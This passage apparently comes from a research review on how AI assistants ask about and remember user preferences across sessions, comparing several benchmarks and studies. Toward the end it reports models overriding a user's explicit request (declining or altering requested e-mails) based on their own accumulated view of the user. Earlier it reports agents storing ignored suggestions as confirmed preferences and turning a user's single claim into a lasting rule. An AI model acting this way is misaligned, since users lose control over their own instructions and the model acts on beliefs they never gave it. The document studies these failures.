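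As Wang and colleagues note, the result follows from the definitions. Its condition can also fail, because learning one preference may make another more useful. In one of their tests, knowing a user's favourite cuisine would have gained at most 0.070 on any task, slightly less than the 0.075 penalty for asking. Once the assistant knew how far the user would travel to a restaurant, the gain rose to 0.095, so the assistant asked about cuisine under the current-task rule.

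### How common are such preferences?

Wang and colleagues built the ActiveWebPref benchmark to measure what a question is worth over many sessions. It has 16 families of tasks in travel, dining, shopping, scheduling and work. Each simulated user has 27 attributes, about half of them hidden at the start. Some attributes, such as a favourite colour, never affect any task. The user answers a question only if it concerns a single attribute, and refuses highly sensitive questions, though a refused question still counts as effort.

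Each task offers a list of options, and the same fixed program chooses among them for every questioning method. The choice scores 0 if it breaks one of the user's firm requirements, and otherwise between 0.2 and 1 depending on its quality and its fit with the user's preferences. Because these scores are exact, the evaluator can calculate without a judge what any unasked question would have been worth.

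The paper's method, Active Preference Acquisition (APA), estimates the benefit of knowing a preference from sample tasks:

V(m) = Σ n(f) · R(m, f) · I(m, f)

For each task family f, n(f) is the expected number of future tasks, R(m, f) is the share of sample tasks in which preference m matters, and I(m, f) is the average gain from knowing it in those tasks. If the assistant expects five flight bookings, and seat preference matters in two thirds of the samples with an average gain of 0.06, multiplying the three gives an estimate of 0.20. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, proposes which unknown preferences to consider and forecasts the mix of tasks. APA then subtracts a penalty for asking and picks the best questions that fit each interaction's budget.

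Over 20 tasks, the 180 test users had 576 missing preferences that were worth acquiring and fitted the budget. Of these, 198 (34.4%) were amortization-dependent. The current-task rule acquired 10 of them (5.1%) and APA acquired 159 (80.3%).

The effect on the user was much smaller than those percentages suggest. Among the 120 users with at least one amortization-dependent preference, APA's net utility (total task utility minus weighted penalties for asking) was 13.725 over 20 tasks, compared with 13.462 for the current-task rule. The difference of 0.263 is statistically significant (p = 0.021), but it is only about 0.013 per task on a scale from 0 to 1. The current-task rule does well because it asks about nearly all the preferences that matter a lot on a single task.

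These are the averages for all 180 users over ten tasks:

| Questioning method | Questions | Task utility | Net utility | Unnecessary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.289 | 6.289 | – |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 7.263 | 4.918 | 72.8% |
| Ask what Qwen3-8B ranks as most important | 11.3 | 7.080 | 5.631 | 74.1% |
| Current-task rule | 2.0 | 6.853 | 6.664 | 31.4% |
| APA | 3.7 | 7.109 | 6.755 | 38.7% |
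| Planner that knows the answers and future tasks | 2.1 | 7.265 | 7.058 | 2.9% |

APA's lead over the current-task rule is 0.091 here, which is not quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.0615). Asking everything was worse than asking nothing because it raised task utility by 0.97, but the penalty for asking was 2.35. The gap nearly closed when the answers could be used in ten further tasks. Among the 120 users above, asking everything scored 12.153 and asking nothing scored 12.437.

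APA still asks too many questions. Nearly two in five brought no benefit within the ten tasks. The planner in the last row also loses utility for each question, but it has advance information about which answers will be useful. Over 20 tasks, it acquired only 44.9% of the amortization-dependent preferences and still reached a higher net utility than APA (14.267 versus 13.725). A high acquisition rate is therefore a poor target for an assistant. No real assistant could match this planner, but its results show that much of the possible gain would come from choosing questions better.

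The planner also never needed to ask about a preference before the first task that used it when the question was worth asking only because later tasks would use the answer too. Nora's assistant could wait until she books a flight to ask about seats, as long as it considers her later flights when deciding whether to ask.

Phone-operating agents face a similar trade-off between asking too little and too much. In *iPrefBench*, agents asked more of the necessary questions and personalized better when told to clarify open points before starting a task, but a larger share of their questions was unnecessary.

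### The first questions for a new user

An assistant knows almost nothing about a new user, but it can use what it knows about other people. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this, called CAPE. CAPE first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. For a new user, it picks the question whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty, updates its estimates of all the other preferences after each answer, and predicts the whole profile after five questions.

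In one example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE asks both whether they want a conversational tone. It then asks the user who strongly does about humour, and the user who strongly doesn't about formal definitions. Five questions were enough to find all three of each user's preferences.

The tests covered four kinds of reasoning problem, with simulated users who each cared about two to four of the 20 to 30 possible preferences. A score of 0 corresponds to a generic reply, and 100 to a reply from a model that knows the user's full profile:

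| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions, average user's preferences | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Five questions, Llama-3.1-8B trained by trial and error | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Five questions, CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE averages 80.8 and the trained language model 68.5. But assuming that every new user is average gives 75.5 without asking any questions, so CAPE's five questions add about five points. Five adaptively chosen questions did about as well as six random ones. Most of CAPE's success comes from information about what people usually want and which preferences go together.

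Whether five points justify five questions depends on how often the assistant can reuse the answers, which Bose and colleagues don't address. To focus on needs specific to one task, they also removed preferences that appeared in 10% or more of the tasks, but those are the preferences an assistant would be most likely to use again. CAPE picks questions by how much they reduce uncertainty, without accounting for what the answers would change or the burden of asking. As Howard's company example shows, the value of knowing a quantity isn't necessarily proportional to how uncertain it is.

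### What the estimate depends on

PPV needs a forecast of future tasks. If Nora's promotion means that colleagues now visit the suppliers, her seat preference loses its value however well the assistant knows it. In ActiveWebPref, though, Wang and colleagues found no measurable difference when they replaced the forecast with the assumption that all 16 task families were equally likely. Net utility over ten tasks was 6.755 with the forecast and 6.760 without it. They suggest that the benchmark's tasks may be too regular for a better forecast to help, or that Qwen3-8B may be too weak to produce one.

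The result from a simpler method supports the view that forecasting added little. This method asks first about whatever would matter most in any one task family, regardless of how often such tasks occur. When limited to as much questioning as APA used for each user, it reached a net utility of 6.683, slightly above the current-task rule. However, the limit gave it a rough stopping point that it couldn't have worked out alone.

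The horizon matters more. The table gives APA's net utility minus that of the current-task rule, for the ordinary test users and for 60 others whom Wang and colleagues selected because they had many amortization-dependent preferences:

| Number of tasks | 180 ordinary users | 60 selected users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.011 | −0.017 |
| 3 | −0.021 | −0.015 |
| 5 | −0.004 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.354 |
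| 20 | 0.175 | 1.296 |

Counting future uses gave almost no benefit over the first five tasks, so a test with only a few sessions would miss the later benefit. APA also had access to the number of remaining tasks, whereas a real assistant has no way to tell whether a new user will stay for a year or leave next week. If it overestimates how long the user will stay, it asks questions whose answers never help enough to justify asking.

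Knowing two answers can also be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. Someone who flies business class may care less about which seat they get, so the two preferences overlap and knowing both can be worth less than the sum. In Howard's bidding problem, knowing both the company's costs and the rival bid was worth 29/96, more than the 28/96 their separate values add up to. APA handles overlap by recalculating the remaining values after each answer. But it picks one question at a time, so it could miss a pair of questions that are only useful together, as in Boutilier's example.

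Preferences may expire before they have repaid the cost of asking. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Nora's seat preference changes between one flight and the next, and that an outdated answer is worth nothing. The expected gain over four flights falls from 0.20 to

0.05 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) ≈ 0.148

which is just below the cost of 0.15. If the assistant acts on the outdated answer and does worse than it would have by guessing, the question is worth even less. ActiveWebPref leaves this out. Its users never change their minds and every stored answer is correct, so the benchmark can't measure what it would be worth to ask Nora again.

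Finally, someone has to decide how much to penalize a question for bothering the user. Dong and colleagues set the penalty per question themselves, and Wang and colleagues assign one to each attribute and then choose how heavily to weigh effort and disclosure. These choices can reverse a result. If every penalty in ActiveWebPref had been 60% lower, asking everything would have beaten asking nothing over ten tasks. The penalty also strongly affects APA's behaviour. Without it, APA asked 1.79 times as many questions and its net utility fell by 0.257, almost three times its lead over the current-task rule.

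A fixed penalty per question is also a crude model of annoyance. The fifth question in a row probably bothers Nora more than the first, and she may welcome a question before an expensive booking but find the same one irritating when she is in a hurry. People may even like being asked. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who got clarifying questions from a language model were more satisfied than those who didn't, but they also spent less time reviewing the response and were more willing to use it unchanged. They were more likely to leave a mistake in place if it concerned something the model had asked them about. This could be another drawback of asking, because a user who checks less carefully gives the assistant fewer corrections to learn from.

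## Do existing tests give an assistant credit for asking?

A test that scores each session separately, or stops after two or three, can make a worthwhile question look like a mistake, because much of the question's benefit can come in later sessions.

Suppose Nora's assistant asks in session 1 whether she wants short answers for everything or just for contracts. The exchange takes one extra turn. In each later session the answer saves half a turn on average, because Nora has fewer unsuitable replies to put right. Over a test of n sessions, the assistant saves

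(n − 1) / 2 − 1

turns in total. A two-session test shows a loss of 0.5 turns, a three-session test breaks even, and a 20-session test shows a gain of 8.5, all for the same question.

Measuring first-turn success penalizes questions too heavily. In the coding benchmark CAPA, a session can't be a first-turn success if the assistant asks anything before submitting code, even if one short question leads to perfect code. Counting corrections, as in MultiSessionCollab, doesn't penalize questions at all, even though they make the conversation longer.

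A learning curve can make a useless question look helpful. If a session normally takes 10 turns, an assistant that asks one pointless question in session 1 takes 11 turns there and 10 in every later session, so it seems to improve. A test could reveal the extra turn by comparing the assistant's total turns across all sessions with its total when instructed not to ask questions.

### Credit within the current task

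In a fixed-history test, the assistant can't ask questions while the history is forming. Most tests that do allow questions give credit only for their immediate benefit. *Ask Now, Use Later*, by Wu and colleagues, introduces the benchmark ATRBench and compares it with 12 others. Three of these don't score initiative, three score only unrequested actions or suggestions, and six score questions, but only for what they contribute to the current task.

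One of the six is *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), which follows users over a long period. Some of the users' preferences depend on circumstances the assistant can't see, such as who is accompanying the user, so the assistant has to ask. But the answer serves the current decision. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for choosing questions in coding tasks, reports a "turn-discounted key question rate", which accounts for when a question is asked within a task. This suits a one-off task but doesn't reflect how often the answer will be useful afterwards.

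In MemPABench, a user's preferences include whether the assistant should check before acting and how it should request missing information, so the same question can be right for one user and wrong for another. Li and colleagues found five settings that assistants often failed to follow even when told about them. Two of these concern how to request information, and under both, the assistants mostly asked too little and guessed the missing facts. The benchmark offers little reward for asking about a preference directly, since its simulated users may not name the setting they want.

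### How ATRBench tests questions for later use

ATRBench tests whether an assistant will ask about something that the current task doesn't require but a later one will. Its 20 invented users have 284 hidden rules in total, about 14 each. A rule is a lasting preference that the user doesn't volunteer, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. The rules cover travel, reservations, shopping, scheduling, files and messages.

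Each user first has 22 to 38 learning sessions (568 across all users), in which the assistant handles everyday tasks and may ask questions. Wu and colleagues generated these tasks without reference to the rules, though 72% of the rules concern a type of action that comes up in at least one task. In one session, the assistant helps a user reply to a message and then asks whether it should always draft messages of that kind for review. The user does want this for editorial or culturally sensitive messages, so the question matches one of the user's rules.

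The software that supplies the hidden answers uses one language model to detect questions about lasting preferences and another to look for a matching rule. If no rule matches, the simulated user says they have no strong preference.

The evaluator then freezes the record of all these sessions and runs 284 test sessions, one per rule. The user is offline, so the assistant has to act on what it already knows. In one test, the rule requires a tentative reply to an invitation that clashes with another event. The assistant accepted the invitation and later tried to reschedule, but it failed the test because only the first relevant action counts.

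This design separates three steps that a single score would mix together:

- Asking is the number of questions about lasting preferences per learning session.
- Acquiring is the share of those questions that hit a rule, together with the share of all rules that the assistant discovers.
- Applying is the share of tests that the assistant passes when it has discovered the relevant rule.

Wu and colleagues ran each model in four conditions. In the first, they gave the model no guidance about asking. In the second, they told it in the prompt that it could ask about lasting preferences, and that questions use up the user's patience but can prevent later errors. In the third, they required it to ask exactly one such question per session, once the task was mostly finished. In the fourth, they skipped the learning sessions and gave it the relevant rule before each test.

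### Few questions, and few that hit

These are the shares of test sessions passed:

| Model | No guidance | May ask | Must ask once per session | Told the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 13.3% | 24.9% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 15.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.1% | 32.0% | 26.5% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20.3% | 19.4% | 25.3% | 93.0% |
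| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.4% | 21.3% | 18.2% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.0% | 21.2% | 23.9% | 89.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.7% | 23.2% | 26.5% | 93.0% |

Models were 62.1 to 76.6 points more accurate when they knew the relevant rule. When models were prompted to ask, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recovered the most of that gap, 15.5%. Most of the companies whose models were tested have since released newer ones.

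The size of the gap partly reflects how Wu and colleagues chose the tests. They kept a test only if a simulated agent with access to the rule usually took the right action and one without access usually failed. The gap therefore overstates how much a typical preference matters in a typical task.

The next table shows what the models did in the learning sessions. The first figure in each cell is for models that were free to ask, and the second is for models that had to:

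| Model | Questions per session | Questions that hit a rule | Rules discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.01 / 1.00 | too few / 9.4% | 0.4% / 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.14 / 1.01 | 22.4% / 8.9% | 7.1% / 15.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.51 / 1.01 | 13.1% / 8.7% | 12.0% / 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.80 / 1.00 | 10.1% / 6.0% | 13.3% / 11.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.01 / 0.96 | too few / 8.1% | 0.7% / 10.3% |
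| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.00 / 0.09 | none / 4.2% | 0.0% / 1.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.01 / 0.98 | too few / 8.6% | 0.6% / 14.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.05 / 0.97 | 16.7% / 10.4% | 2.1% / 13.3% |

When asking was optional, only the two Gemini models asked regularly. Requiring a question got every model except MiniMax M2.7 to ask regularly, but about nine in ten of those questions failed to uncover a rule. Claude Opus 4.7 asked seven times as many questions when required to, but discovered only about twice as many rules. It seems to have asked better questions when it could choose when to ask.

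Applying the rules was a smaller problem. The four models that discovered a meaningful number of rules when free to ask had pass rates between 78% and 100% on those rules.

The hit rates probably understate how good the questions were. When Wu and colleagues checked the matching by hand, 10 of 100 recorded hits were wrong, and so were 4 of 100 recorded misses. Misses were about nine times as common as hits, so these error rates imply that about 12.5% of all questions matched a rule, compared with the recorded 9.9%. After each overlooked match, the simulated user said it had no strong preference when it did. Even a broad question can reveal only one rule, and the simulated users have no preferences beyond their few rules. A real person could answer many more questions, though not all the answers would be useful.

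The gap was at least 62.7 points in all three reruns with Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Smaller differences varied more between runs. When it had to ask, DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 31.6% in the reruns, up from 26.5% in the main run, so one run isn't enough to say which prompt suits a given model better.

### What an interrogator would earn

ATRBench's main score doesn't penalize questions, and the simulated user doesn't become less willing to answer as questions add up. Wu and colleagues include a cost of interaction in their formal definition of the goal, but they report it only as a separate count of questions asked.

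An assistant that asked ten questions in every learning session would ask each user about 284 questions, or 20 per rule. If it discovered all the rules this way, it could score about as well as an assistant that was told them. Wu and colleagues didn't test such an assistant, since the condition that required questions allowed only one per session.

Subtracting a cost would change the ranking. The table below counts each additional test passed as 1, relative to the same model without guidance, and takes off either 0.05 or 0.1 per question. (The number of questions logged in the whole experiment implies that models without guidance asked almost none.) The costs are invented, and the other figures are approximate averages per user:

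| Model and condition | Questions | Additional tests passed | Net gain at 0.05 | Net gain at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, may ask | 4.0 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, may ask | 14.5 | 1.56 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, may ask | 22.7 | 1.69 | 0.55 | −0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, must ask | 28.7 | 1.41 | −0.03 | −1.46 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passes the most additional tests, but it ranks third of the four with a penalty of 0.05 per question. Claude Opus 4.7 leads when the penalty is 0.1 because it asked few questions. If Opus questioned its users extensively and learned every rule, it would pass about ten more tests per user, but its 284 questions would incur a penalty of 14.2 at 0.05 each, for a net loss of about 4.

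ATRBench also undercounts the benefit of asking, because each rule matters in only one test. If every rule came up in three later tasks, requiring Opus to ask would give a slightly higher net gain than leaving it free to ask (2.8 compared with 2.6), at a penalty of 0.05 per question. A fair score therefore needs both a penalty per question and a realistic number of later uses of each answer. ActiveWebPref has both, and Wang and colleagues found that asking everything scored worse there than asking nothing.

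### After a question, people check less

User satisfaction and the number of corrections are harder to interpret as measures of what a question is worth, because people check answers less after being asked questions, as in the experiment in *Is That Clear?*

In that study, 180 people each used a chatbot for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a group dinner. For half of them, the chatbot asked two questions about their preferences before answering. One of the three answers met all the stated requirements, and the other two each broke one requirement. In a task about buying a smart lock, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The chatbot asked whether the person wanted to install it themselves and followed their choice, but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

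| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Correct answers used unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers used unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Answers followed by a request for changes | 54% | 40% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Some of the drop in requests is a real benefit. People asked for something better suited to their tastes after 11% of answers, down from 19%, as one would expect if the questions had already brought out those tastes. But people also accepted more faulty answers.

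Most of that increase came from mistakes in the parts of the decision that the chatbot had asked about. People used answers with these mistakes unchanged 60% of the time, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. They also pointed out the mistake less often (23% versus 37%). They may have been less careful because they felt the matter was settled, or the answer may have looked right because it matched the preference they had just given. The study can't separate these explanations, because the questions also made the answers more personal.

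The evidence that the two groups differed in how often they noticed mistakes is weaker. Those who had answered questions pointed out 30% of the mistakes and the others 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. The decisions also had no real consequences, and each person used the chatbot only once.

Still, the results are a reason not to count every avoided correction as a benefit. If Nora makes fewer corrections after a question, her assistant may have understood her better, or she may have stopped checking. MultiSessionCollab's simulated users can't show this drop in checking, because they object to every broken preference no matter how many questions they have answered. In a study with real people, the evaluator could plant known mistakes and report how many go uncorrected, alongside satisfaction and the number of corrections.

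### How many questions will people answer?

People will answer many questions when doing so helps them right away. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) showed paid crowd workers a product, then had them find it again by answering "yes", "no" or "not sure" to a series of questions. The workers could stop whenever they liked.

In one version, the system ignored wrong answers and used the correct ones instead. The 53 participants answered an average of 11.4 questions per product (median 7), at about seven seconds each. Most stopped because they had found the product, and 14% because they were tired of answering. In the other version, the system used people's actual answers and took longer to find the product. The 48 participants answered an average of 21 questions (median 14), and 34% stopped because they were tired. In *Towards Question-based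 Recommender Systems* (2020), a similar study with 21 crowd workers, the average was 15 questions and the median 12.

These figures are probably too high for an assistant that asks questions to help in future sessions. The participants were paid, the questions needed only a tap, and each answer visibly brought them closer to the product. If an assistant asks Nora how she likes her meetings arranged while she is trying to send an invoice, she gets no immediate benefit from answering. None of these studies followed people over months of repeated questions.

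Users' tolerance for questions also depends on how and when the assistant asks them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), all or nearly all participants in one study answered a health chatbot's questions directly, but only one in ten did so in another. People in the second study often skimmed the chatbot's long answers, and the questions sometimes came in the middle of the text. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) found that questions inviting people to explore or reflect were especially useful for advice, creative work and research.

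Timing may matter even more. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on security or software architecture. It also cites a study of 65 people in which 90% preferred a coding assistant that took account of what they were doing, compared with 47% for a persistent version. Neither turn counts nor fixed penalties reflect these differences.

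People's answers also aren't always right. In the two versions of the experiment by Zou and colleagues, 17.3% and 12.2% of answers contradicted the product's description. The participants were recalling a product they had just read about, so the figures may not apply to questions about their own preferences. ATRBench, like ActiveWebPref, assumes the user's answers are correct, so it can't show what happens when an assistant stores a wrong answer and relies on it in later sessions.

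## How does an assistant come to hold a wrong belief about its user for good?

A wrong answer from the user can put an error in the user model, but an assistant can also create one from a true remark. Nora is about to board a plane when her assistant shows her a draft e-mail to a supplier. "Just send it," she replies, meaning this one e-mail. The assistant records that she wants supplier e-mails sent without review, and from then on it sends them. She would rather approve each one, but she seldom opens her sent folder, so she says nothing.

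If the assistant never checks that note again, it has a frozen misreading, which is a wrong belief about the user that it keeps acting on and no longer tests. Forgetting the note would do less harm, because the assistant might go back to showing Nora its drafts, which is what she wants. Knowing that it lacked the information would also do less harm, because the assistant could still ask her. A belief that was right when it formed can also become a frozen misreading after the user's preference changes, as preferences do in HorizonBench.

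In interviews in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users of AI companions describe such misreadings. One user often confided in their companion, which concluded that they wanted a listener more than an adviser. "I do not need him to be a listener," the user objected. Another user's companion treated them as introverted in every situation, although they were sometimes outgoing. The interviews can't show how common such misreadings are.

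### A suggestion becomes a preference

Some misreadings begin with something the assistant said. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as accepting every invitation when the user's calendar is free. In one version of the history the user agrees, and in another the user ignores the proposal and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. When an invitation arrives months later, the assistant should accept it in the first case and ask the user in the second.

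The best combination of model and memory system got both cases right 23% of the time. The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3.8-Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Flash. These are all small or fast versions, so larger ones may do better. With a memory system, the models tested carried out the proposed action 9 to 38 percentage points more often after an ignored proposal than when nobody had proposed anything.

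In one case, the assistant suggested buying audiobooks read by their authors instead of by celebrities. The user changed the subject and asked when their passport expired. The memory system LangMem then recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks" and cited as evidence the user's choice of an author-narrated memoir, although the user had chosen nothing. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four models followed the supposed preference without checking it.

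Chen and colleagues also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents kept a proposal in memory that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86–100% of the time. The agents had no grounds for recording these proposals as the user's wishes, though some of the records may be correct, because someone who ignores a suggestion may still like it.

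### A remark becomes a rule

Nora did say "Just send it", but the assistant wrongly made the remark firmer and broader. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures this step with the Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark. Each of its 1,600 tasks has a first chat, in which the user makes a claim, and then a new session with three questions that don't mention the claim. Only the agent's own notes carry over. In one task, the user insists that people should catalogue all their belongings and never discard any. In the next session, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients, and the agent tells the clients to catalogue every item.

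Across 16 models and two agent frameworks, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of cases when the agent had saved it and in 35.6% when it hadn't. Agents may save claims they would have favoured anyway, which could explain some of the difference, but it was still 28.4 points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task. The newest models they tested, including GPT-6 Sol and GLM-5.3, did better overall, but still relied on the claim more often when they had saved it (40.8% of cases) than when they hadn't (16.8%).

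In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example as a stable preference or a fact. In 25.0%, it left out that the claim came from the user. One agent turned a single opinion into a statement about the user's background and philosophy. It is unclear exactly what the 38.8% measures, because for MiniMax-M3 the paper reports a higher rate of overstated claims (34.1%) than of saved ones (22.8%). That would be impossible if both rates were shares of all runs and counted only saved notes.

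Casual remarks seem less likely than instructions to cause this problem. When the user presented claims as a passing opinion, the Hermes agent saved 23% of them and the OpenClaw agent saved 7%. When the user presented the same claims as a method for future tasks, Hermes saved 57% and OpenClaw saved 77%. An agent that saves few remarks has fewer chances to misread its user, though it still can.

A saved claim also affects answers on other subjects. When the follow-up questions concerned a different area of life from the claim, reliance on it was 43.4% with a saved note and 17.8% without. Nora's assistant might also send her private e-mails without review.

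### Why the note stays

Once the assistant has written the note, it may no longer have the evidence against it. Chen and colleagues checked whether an independent reader could tell from the stored memory if the user had accepted a proposal. The reader could tell in 14% of the paired cases with LangMem and 24% with Mem0, compared with 81% with the full conversation. Nora's assistant can't reconsider "Just send it" if its memory contains only the rule it drew from those words.

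Memory systems also tend to keep what they have. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) deliberately imitates this tendency in its test prompt, which tells the model not to remove earlier entries "unless the new message directly contradicts them". Under that rule, an entry stays in memory if the user simply stops mentioning the subject. The paper acknowledges that a memory will naturally grow under such an instruction, and that seeing what models do by themselves would require a neutral prompt.

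An assistant may keep a wrong belief even after direct contradiction. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory placed it in the wrong room and listed an unknown substance in an empty metal pot. One update corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot. That claim remained in memory through repeated observations of the empty pot, then became vague and finally disappeared. The error about the room later came back. The agent was tracking its surroundings, which are easier to observe than a person's wishes.

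*Belief Memory* (2026) attributes self-reinforcing errors to storing each memory as a single certain conclusion. It proposes storing the alternatives as well, with probabilities. Nora's assistant would then record that she probably wants e-mails sent without review but may want to review them first. This helps only if the assistant updates the probabilities properly in response to what happens next.

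### Why the assistant stops asking

Suppose that after a remark from Nora, the assistant puts the odds at 9 to 1 that she wants supplier e-mails sent without review, when in fact she wants to review them. Twenty e-mails are still to come, one per session. The assistant scores 1 for handling an e-mail as she wishes and 0 otherwise, and it loses 0.15 for each question it asks.

The assistant treats each session without a complaint as mild approval and multiplies the odds by 1.5. That would be correct if, for example, users stayed silent 90% of the time when they were content and 60% of the time when they weren't. After k silent sessions, the odds are 9 × 1.5^k to 1, and the assistant's estimate of the chance that it is wrong is

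p(k) = 1 / (1 + 9 × 1.5^k)

If the answer to a question settles the matter, it improves each remaining task by p(k) on average. Before subtracting the cost, the question is therefore worth (20 − k) × p(k):

| Silent sessions | Tasks left | Odds for the wrong preference | Estimated value of asking | Value if silence means nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 9 to 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 68 to 1 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
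| 6 | 14 | 103 to 1 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 519 to 1 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

From the sixth silent session on, the assistant no longer expects the question to help enough to justify the 0.15 penalty for asking. This can happen even if it considers all the remaining tasks, as the methods based on future value do, because it calculates correctly from a wrong belief. After ten sessions, asking Nora would improve all ten remaining tasks, for a total gain of 10, but the assistant expects a gain of only 0.02.

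An assistant that considers future sessions would avoid this by asking in the first one, when the question is worth 2.0. It would keep the wrong belief for good only if something delayed the question for six sessions, such as a user in a hurry or more urgent questions. An assistant that considers only the current task never asks, because the gain of 0.1 on the first e-mail is already smaller than the penalty for asking.

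The note-writing errors described above can make asking the user not worthwhile from the first task. If the assistant's memory records the preference as a confirmed fact, the assistant may start at odds of 999 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Asking then seems to be worth only 0.02, even with all 20 tasks ahead.

### Two ways for learning to fail

Economists have studied a similar trap since the 1970s in bandit problems, where someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns only about the options they try. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied this to a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. In general, even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never find out, as Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) explain in their review of this work in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*. This failure to find out is called incomplete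 learning.

Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi give an example with two possible demand curves. At price p, the probability of a sale is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both curves give a probability of 0.5 at p = 1. A seller thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the second curve is true, and always sets the price with the highest expected revenue for the next sale. Averaging the two curves with these weights gives a sale probability of 1 − 0.5p, so expected revenue is p × (1 − 0.5p), which is highest at exactly p = 1. The seller charges 1, where neither a sale nor a refusal is evidence for one curve over the other. The seller's estimate therefore stays at two thirds forever, and the seller loses about 8% of the achievable revenue if the first curve is true and 6% if the second is.

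Sending Nora's e-mails unseen is like charging that price. She doesn't look at them, so she will probably say nothing whichever preference she has, and the assistant can't learn her preference from her silence. If it accounted for this, its odds would stay at 9 to 1.

*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out that the classic result, in which even the best policy can learn incompletely, depends on discounting, which means counting later rewards for less than earlier ones. Without discounting, the corresponding rule does learn completely. The seller in the pricing example fails for a simpler reason, because it considers only the next sale. For an assistant, the limited number of remaining tasks has an effect like discounting, because there may be too few left to make asking a question worthwhile.

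Nora's assistant makes a second mistake by using a wrong model of how she behaves. The model allows for a contented user who is usually silent and a discontented one who often complains, but not for Nora, who is discontented and silent. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, beliefs become confined to a set of possibilities as observations accumulate, and that this set depends partly on the model. The set contains only the truth if the model is correct, but it can contain several possibilities if the model is wrong, and the belief needn't settle on one of them.

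In Nora's case, more sessions make the assistant more confident in the wrong preference, even if she occasionally complains. With the silence rates above, a complaint divides the odds on that preference by 4. If Nora complained in one session out of ten, the odds would still grow by about 25% per session on average. They would stop growing only if she complained in more than about 23% of sessions.

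If silence were as informative as the assistant assumes, discontented users would rarely stay silent for long, and stopping would be a reasonable choice that turns out wrong for a few users. If silence carries no information, the assistant still misreads one user in ten after ten sessions, however confident it has become.

### When the user asks for something else

An assistant can let its understanding of a user override the user's current instruction. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) calls this relational schema lock-in when it happens without the user's permission. The relational schema is the assistant's accumulated understanding of the user and of how it should help them.

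Yang had six models talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed an employee, Alex, in a reorganization. In two versions, the conversation reached the conclusion that the removal was right, though with some doubts in one of them, and the executive then asked for an e-mail offering Alex the job back. In a third version, the executive came to regret the removal and then asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return. In a second test, a founder worked with the model on taking a company public, decided against it, and asked for an e-mail telling the board that the company would stay private.

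| Model | Alex message delivered | Delivered messages with unrequested changes | Board e-mail written as asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 of 26 | 0 of 15 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 of 34 | 7 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 of 44 | 1 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 of 44 | 1 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board e-mail) | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 | 0 of 15 |

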